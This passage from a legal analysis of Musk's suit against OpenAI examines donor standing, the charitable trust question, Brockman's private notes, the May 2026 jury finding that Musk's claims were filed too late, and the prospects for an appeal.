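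The surrounding law is also unsettled. The appeals court in *Pinkert* did not decide whether a donor's advisory role is a property right, a contractual right or something else. In February 2026 Richard Fox, a lawyer who wrote a treatise on charitable giving, described the enforceability of advisory privileges as "largely untested" when discussing *Peterson v. WaterStone*. In that case, the adviser to a $21 million fund says the sponsor stopped considering his recommendations. Council on Foundations' *Court Cases We Are Monitoring* still listed the case as active in November 2026, along with an appeal in Tennessee by a woman whom a community foundation had removed as adviser to a family fund. The Tennessee trial court had treated the fund agreement as a completed gift, not an enforceable contract. Both suits are against sponsors, so neither will decide whether a donor can sue the charity that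 receives the sponsor's grant. But if courts find that advisers have no enforceable rights, the judge's second distinction will be harder to defend.

### Whether Musk named a specific purpose

Even a direct donor needs a trust to enforce. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's two terms, open source and nonprofit status, only repeated OpenAI's own public commitments. They cited the Internal Revenue Service's definition of a donor restriction, under which the restriction must be narrower than the purposes in a charity's articles of incorporation.

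The judge held that a donor's terms can create a trust even if they match what the charity already does. She relied on the Restatement's example of a gift to a hospital for medical research, since research is already a normal part of a research hospital's work. She also found a genuine factual dispute about whether Musk had attached his terms at all, and left that question for trial.

The hospital comparison is imperfect because a hospital also treats patients and puts up buildings, so a gift for research rules out some of its ordinary spending. A term that OpenAI "remain a nonprofit" does not single out any part of its work. Musk had a better argument available. The certificate's wording on open source was hedged, and it did not mention for-profit subsidiaries, so an unqualified promise on either point would have gone further than the charter. Musk would have had to prove that someone made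 such a promise, though, and his later testimony that he relied on the mission and the charter fits OpenAI's account better than his own.

Musk's lawyers also argued that the rule about general-purpose gifts applies only to ordinary donors, not to a charity's founders. The judge called this argument "novel, and unsupported" and did not rule on it.

### Brockman's private notes

The order drew most attention for its quotations from files that Brockman kept in 2017, which Musk's side called a diary. In September, while the founders were arguing over control, Brockman wrote that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In November, after he and Altman had assured Musk that they were committed to the nonprofit, he wrote that he did not want to say they were committed, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was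 a lie." A b-corp is a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. He also wrote that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him."

The judge relied on the notes in ruling on the fraud claim, not the trust claim. Under California law, a promise can be fraudulent if the person making it does not intend to keep it. OpenAI's lawyers argued that the 2017 assurances were vague expressions of feeling, and that Musk had already given most of the money. She answered that the timing affected damages or whether the claim was late, and that the notes "could be read to suggest" an intention to deceive. Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, told Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) that the ruling confirmed "substantial evidence" of "knowingly false assurances," but the judge found only that the question needed a trial.

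The notes have limited value for the trust claim. Musk never saw them when he was donating, so they cannot show what terms he attached to his gifts. They do suggest that Brockman knew how much the nonprofit form mattered to Musk. Even on the fraud claim, the most damaging passages were written about two months after Altman's September 2017 email, so they are better evidence about the reassurances that continued into January 2018 than about that email.

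In *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026), Sam Brunson, who teaches nonprofit law at Loyola University Chicago, gave the most detailed academic comment on this evidence. He said donors generally cannot sue when a charity changes course, and that a fraud claim is the way around this rule. But the judge had already let Musk sue as a donor, so Musk did not need a fraud claim for that purpose. Brunson's doubt about the fraud claim itself is more persuasive. Nonprofits may own profitable businesses, and without an explicit promise never to create a for-profit subsidiary, he found it "hard to see how [Musk] was defrauded." The article also reports his view that the nonprofit keeps all the upside from the business, but this is wrong. The 2019 structure gave investors the first share of profits, and *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (Murray and Andhov, 2026) puts the nonprofit's stake after the restructuring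 at 26 percent.

The judge also sent to trial the claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach its duties to donors. In early 2018 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. He could not imagine they had funded an open effort so that it could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back." This part of the order matters to other companies that invest in a charity's commercial arm, because Microsoft had to face trial even though its contracts with OpenAI disclosed no duty to Musk.

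### What the order says about lateness

OpenAI did not argue in its motion that the trust claim was filed too late, and the order covers the statute of limitations only for fraud (three years) and unjust enrichment (two years).

Musk sued in August 2024, so his fraud claim was too late if he discovered, or should have discovered, the alleged fraud before August 2021. OpenAI's lawyers pointed to his testimony that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was being "swindled," and to the draft announcement of the for-profit arm that he received in 2019. Musk replied that OpenAI had changed gradually and had told him little about the profit cap or the transfer of assets, so he could not have known the full extent until 2023. The judge found both accounts plausible enough to need a trial. Timing later decided the whole case, including the trust claim.

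### The debate over wider donor enforcement

Scholars of nonprofit law seem to have written little about the order itself. *Opinion Allowing Elon Musk's Claims Against OpenAI to Go Forward*, a post on the Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, summarized the result and expressly gave no opinion. The doubts Chan Loui had raised earlier on 80,000 Hours were about Musk defending the public's interest, whereas the January order let him sue as a donor enforcing the terms of his own gift.

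On its face, the ruling considerably widens donors' ability to enforce the terms of their gifts. The donor in *L.B. Research* had a written agreement with detailed conditions. Musk reached trial even though he had no gift document, his money had passed through intermediaries, and his terms largely repeated the charity's own mission. Many large donors could make a similar claim if they had a few encouraging emails.

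The best empirical evidence on whether this would burden charities favors the judge. In *Donor Standing to Enforce Charitable Gifts in the 21st Century*, McLaughlin (2025) found no flood of vexatious suits in the states that allow donors to sue. McLaughlin also supports the judge's claim of a "modern trend" and attributes it partly to weak oversight by attorneys general, but describes the trend as haphazard, with arbitrary factors deciding which rule applies to a gift, and recommends a uniform law. These states' experience may also be a poor guide to a rule as broad as the January order's, because a charity would find it harder to end a suit early if it were based on emails instead of a written agreement.

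Legislators can limit that burden in ways a judge cannot easily. ACTA, a group that campaigns on university governance, supports an Ohio bill that covers breaches of gift agreements with state universities. Under the bill, a donor must first notify the attorney general of a breach, may sue only if 180 days pass without a response, and has six years after discovering the breach to file suit. Critics of such measures fear unnecessary lawsuits and unreasonable conditions on gifts. The January order has no waiting period and does not require an agreement.

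Philanthropy Roundtable, a donors' group that promotes a model bill on donor standing, asked in *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy* whether Musk had found a new way for donors to sue, through an implied contract between individuals. The trial could not have settled that question because Musk had dropped his implied-contract claim in October 2025.

The order has limited force as precedent. A federal trial judge's reading of California law does not bind state courts, other federal judges or even the same judge in a later case. Only the California Supreme Court can settle whether settlors may sue, and the two federal decisions that OpenAI cited still support the opposite view. Other donors can cite the order for its reasoning, but a charity can cite *Patton* in response. On appeal, federal judges would also have to determine whether Musk had standing under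 Article III, even if OpenAI did not raise the donor-advised funds again.

The two sides were still arguing about Musk's right to sue during the trial. On April 30, 2026, both filed briefs on whether OpenAI and Altman had "solicited" his donations under a California statute on charitable fundraising, according to MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026). Musk's lawyers said the statute let him sue. OpenAI had argued in its October motion that only the attorney general could enforce the statute, and that it did not cover requests made to a charity's own members, a group that included Musk until February 2018.

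## The May 2026 dismissal and what it left undecided

Musk dropped his fraud claims before jury selection began on April 27, 2026, narrowing the case that Judge Gonzalez Rogers had sent to trial in January. According to Fortune (2026), this left two claims against OpenAI, one for breach of charitable trust and one for unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else). A third claim accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting the breach of trust. Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging* explained that the judge had separated these claims from the rest of the suit and tried them early because of their importance to the public.

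In January, Judge Gonzalez Rogers had relied on Brockman's private notes only for the fraud claim. Without that claim, Musk's case depended more on whether his gifts had created a trust.

### Remedies and the advisory jury

Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their leadership roles, dismantle the for-profit business, and award around $130 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI (2026) responded to his amended list of remedies on April 10, and Fortune reported that the company accused him of a "legal ambush" so close to trial. A breach of charitable trust harms the charity even when its own directors commit it, so the nonprofit could be both a defendant to the trust claim and the intended recipient of the money.

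The judge divided the trial into a liability phase with a jury and a remedies phase that she would decide alone. She had earlier indicated that she would not split the trial, but did so only days before it began, according to Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial*.

Even on liability, the jury was advisory. Parties in federal court have a constitutional right to a jury on traditional damages claims such as fraud, but generally not on claims that historically belonged to courts of equity, such as breach of trust. After Musk dropped the fraud claims, the judge could probably have heard the case without a jury. Shari Diamond, a Northwestern law professor who studies juries, said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that judges rarely use advisory juries, but a jury helps make the outcome legitimate.

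### The verdict

The nine jurors deliberated from 8:30 to 10:23 a.m. on May 18. Gonzalez Rogers was already hearing evidence on remedies. Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, who traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, had been testifying for an hour when the clerk interrupted to announce a verdict, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

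The verdict form had eight questions, as MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026) reported. The jurors answered two, finding unanimously that Musk had brought both the trust claim and the unjust enrichment claim too late. According to Chakraborty's review of the completed form in *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*, they then had to skip the questions on whether anyone had broken a trust and whether Microsoft had helped. They also skipped two other defenses: laches, an unreasonable delay that harms the defendant, and unclean hands, misconduct by the plaintiff connected with the claim.

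The Daily Journal reported that the jury also found that the claim against Microsoft was filed too late. This appears to be a mistake, since the jurors never reached that question. The claim that Microsoft aided a breach failed because the underlying breach claim had failed.

Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding immediately. "I've always said I would accept the jury's verdict," she said (Michigan Public, 2026). She added that substantial evidence supported the finding, "which is why I was prepared to dismiss it on the spot" (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, 2026). She was explaining why she had just dismissed Musk's claims, though some reports took her to mean that she would dismiss an appeal on the spot. Only the appeals court can decide an appeal. She did suggest that an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact (Goldman, *Jury rules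 against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

### When Musk's time ran out

The clock started when Musk knew, or should have known, that he had a claim. If that happened before the cut-off date for a claim, he had sued too late. Piedmont Exedra's *In the hands of humans* (2026) gave these limits from the jury instructions:

| Claim | Date Musk sued | Time limit | Cut-off date |
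|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | August 5, 2024 | Three years | August 5, 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | August 5, 2024 | Two years | August 5, 2022 |
| Aiding and abetting (Microsoft) | November 14, 2024 | Three years | November 14, 2021 |

MLex summarized the verdict form differently, giving August 2021 as the cut-off for every claim against OpenAI. The difference probably did not matter, because if Musk knew enough to sue before August 2021, he was too late under either cut-off.

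The main events were:

- **August 2018:** Altman sent Musk a draft term sheet for the for-profit arm.
- **March 2019:** Altman sent Musk a draft of the announcement, and OpenAI launched the for-profit arm. Microsoft invested in July.
- **September 2020:** Musk tweeted that Microsoft had "captured" OpenAI.
- **2021:** OpenAI made a second deal with Microsoft, before the August cut-off.
- **August 5, 2021:** The cut-off date for the trust claim passed.
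- **Late 2022:** By his own account, Musk realized that Altman and Brockman had broken the trust.
- **January 2023:** Microsoft committed another $10 billion.
- **August 5, 2024:** Musk filed the federal suit.

The tweet was awkward for Musk because in it he had complained publicly almost a year before the cut-off for the trust claim. Microsoft's lawyer, Russell Cohen, brought it up repeatedly. Musk had also sued in state court in February 2024, but the term sheet, the announcement and the tweet all came more than three years before that suit too.

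Musk argued that the breach was not complete until the 2023 investment, or at least that he did not know of it until then. He said the 2019 and 2021 deals had not seemed like a problem to him. His lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, called the 2023 deal a "horse of a different color." The deal gave Microsoft access to OpenAI's intellectual property and a larger long-term stake, which grew by 20 percent a year, according to Law360. Molo compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and was selling the Picassos.

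The comparison is partly persuasive, since a donor might reasonably accept a gift shop and object only when it takes over the museum. But it did not fit well with the terms Musk said he had attached to his gifts. If OpenAI had promised to remain purely a nonprofit, it arguably broke that promise in 2019 by creating a for-profit arm, which Musk knew about. If the promise allowed a limited for-profit arm, the 2023 deal could have been the first breach, but Musk would then have needed evidence of a more detailed promise. The emails in the March 2025 order do not specify how much commercial activity would be too much.

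Piedmont Exedra noted that the defendants had a similar difficulty, because they argued that Musk should have realized years earlier that he had a case while denying that they had done anything wrong. This was less damaging, since a defendant may argue that a claim is baseless and that, even if it has merit, it was filed too late.

The jury did not say which event should have alerted Musk. FindLaw overstated the finding when it reported that the jury concluded he was aware before 2021 that OpenAI was no longer a nonprofit. The jurors may have thought only that he should have known he had a claim. The relevant date was August 2021, and OpenAI's nonprofit still exists.

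### The unanswered question of a trust

The trial produced more evidence on the question Gonzalez Rogers had called a toss-up in March 2025. In 2015 Altman asked Musk to donate $30 million over five years. Musk replied, "Let's discuss governance. This is critical," and said he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. Weeks later Altman described a "pure play" nonprofit that would focus on developing AI safely and distributing it widely, Law360 reported.

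These messages are better evidence of the terms of Musk's gifts than the September 2017 emails, because they came before he gave most of the money. But asking to discuss governance does not set a condition, and "pure play" is a vague basis for a permanent ban on for-profit subsidiaries.

The jury instructions may also have made Musk's task harder. The judge narrowed the hospital example from her January order, telling the jury that a trust could arise from a gift for "medical research on a particular disease." Musk said he had donated to support the safe development of open-source AI for humanity's benefit. That purpose is much closer to OpenAI's whole mission than research on one disease is to a hospital's whole mission.

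On unjust enrichment, AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Brockman revealed his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. The defense replied that the nonprofit's own stake was worth roughly $200 billion, making it one of the best-funded charities in the world. This is a good answer to the complaint that the charity lost money but a weaker one to the complaint that its technology now serves a different purpose, because a trust restricts how a charity uses property as well as how much it keeps.

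Microsoft said its checks before investing had found no special conditions on Musk's donations. The jury did not decide whether those checks were adequate, even though Microsoft's technology chief had wondered in 2018 what OpenAI's donors knew.

### How the two sides and outside experts read the result

Musk said he had lost on a "calendar technicality." In a post quoted by The Decoder (2026), he wrote that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity and that "The only question is WHEN they did it!" But the time limit depends on when he knew or should have known about the alleged wrongdoing, and the jury found against him on that question. He also called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge" who had used the jury as a "fig leaf," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

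OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters, "It's not a technical decision, it's a substantive one." He said the jury had found that Musk held back his claims to use them against a competitor. Savitt was right that the jurors had to weigh evidence, because deciding the timing required them to judge what Musk knew or should have known. But they did not have to decide why he waited. Savitt also said that OpenAI is in fact a "mission-driven organization," but the jurors answered no question about that. Piedmont Exedra reported that his clients were happy with the decision even though it did not resolve whether they had stayed true to the mission.

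Most outside experts agreed that the main question remained open. Murray and Andhov wrote that a verdict on a time limit is "a statement about timing, not purpose." James Rubinowitz, a lawyer who lectures on AI in litigation at Cardozo School of Law, told Piedmont Exedra that the case had "ended on a calendar." In *Professor Shubha Ghosh Weighs in on a Possible Appeal by Elon Musk*, published by Syracuse University College of Law, Ghosh said it was "not quite clear" whether the courts would ever reach the substantive issues.

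A different reading, on a page from Fudan University, is that the quick verdict indirectly showed that Musk's moral allegations could not win substantive legal support. The speed does not support this. The jury was quick because the first questions were enough to end the case, and nobody ruled on the allegations about OpenAI's purpose.

### Whether the dismissal is a precedent for looting charities

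In a statement reported by Law360, Musk said he would appeal because a precedent for looting charities would be "incredibly destructive to charitable giving in America." Inshorts' *Musk lawyer says ruling sets a 'new formula for Silicon Valley'* reports that his lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said the ruling could encourage founders to start with a nonprofit and later form a for-profit company that enriches its executives.

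The dismissal binds Musk and the defendants but, like the January order, sets no precedent that other courts must follow. It depended on what one donor knew and when, so the time limit for suing would start on a different date for another donor who discovered a breach later. The finding also does not permit a charity to misuse its assets.

The finding also does not limit an attorney general, who sues for the public and is not responsible for a donor's delay. Section 12596 of California's Government Code gives the state's attorney general ten years to sue to enforce a charitable trust. If OpenAI's 2019 transfer of assets was a breach, that period would run until 2029. A more serious obstacle to such a suit is that California and Delaware decided in October 2025 not to object to the restructuring.

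It is unclear whether Chan Loui has commented on the verdict. But if OpenAI's duty comes from its commitments to the public, as she argued in March 2025, Musk's delay in suing does not end that duty.

Toberoff's warning is more persuasive as a prediction about behavior. A charity can commercialize in small steps, so a donor who sues after the first may seem to be overreacting, and one who waits for a clear breach may miss the deadline. A longer deadline would help. The Ohio bill that ACTA supports would give donors to state universities six years from discovery to sue, and under a similar rule Musk could have relied on everything from the March 2019 announcement onward. Even so, founders who copied OpenAI would take a considerable risk, since they could not know that every large donor would wait and that the state would not sue.

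### Founding promises and AI safety

Each side accused the other of caring too little about AI safety, but Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped them from presenting evidence or arguing at length about it. She also refused to let the lawyers answer jurors' questions on the subject, Law360 reported. Stuart Russell, the AI researcher who had signed the Not For Private Gain letter, testified at the trial, but the judge would not let him say "extinction" before the jury because she thought the word would be prejudicial, according to Piedmont Exedra.

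Gonzalez Rogers said a federal court might one day hold a trial over AI damaging humanity, but "that is not this trial." She also found it ironic that Musk was warning about a for-profit OpenAI while building his own for-profit AI company.

Her reasoning was sound on the existence of a trust, because the danger of AI does not show what terms Musk attached to his gifts. It was harder to apply to the alleged breach, because Musk said his gifts were meant partly for developing AI safely. A jury that found a trust might have had to decide whether OpenAI was doing that, with little evidence about the risks. In practice, the trial was about OpenAI's money and corporate structure. People who want a court to judge whether a lab's technology is dangerous would need a different kind of claim.

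Commentators who looked beyond the verdict doubted that OpenAI's structure would hold it to its founding promises. Murray and Andhov wrote that the nonprofit controls the company "in form," but that in practice OpenAI is "a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder." Piedmont Exedra noted that the nonprofit's board and the company's board differed by only one person, and thought one was unlikely to overrule the other. The states' terms required a second separate director by late October 2026.

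Rubinowitz thought the trial had damaged OpenAI anyway, because "the worst documentary evidence about its governance" was now permanently public. The evidence at trial included Brockman's journal and testimony from former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley about why they had dismissed Altman in 2023. Regulators and investors can use this material whatever happens to Musk's claims. But much of it came out only because a very rich donor paid for years of litigation, and few charities have a donor who could do the same.

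### Where the case stands

Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claims aloud and promised a short written ruling. The written ruling matters more than usual because, as Diamond told Bloomberg Law, an advisory verdict has "no standing" with a higher court. Federal rules require a judge who uses an advisory jury to make her own findings of fact, and an appeals court will overturn those findings only if they are clearly wrong. On appeal, Musk would probably do better to argue a point of law, such as whether the 2023 deal was a separate breach with its own time limit.

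OpenAI's counterclaims and some of Musk's own claims were also unresolved in May. The counterclaims accuse Musk of harassment and of making a sham bid for OpenAI's assets, and the judge had refused to dismiss them in August 2025, according to Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025). A party normally can't appeal until the whole case ends, so Molo planned to ask the judge for permission to appeal at once.

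As of December 2026, it is unconfirmed whether the judge has issued her written findings or entered final judgment, whether either side has filed post-trial motions, and whether the counterclaims are still pending. Musk said in May that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, but it is also unconfirmed whether he has done so. If he won on the time limit, the appeals court would most likely send the case back to the trial court, where he would still have to prove that his gifts created a trust and that OpenAI broke it. OpenAI could still raise laches and unclean hands.
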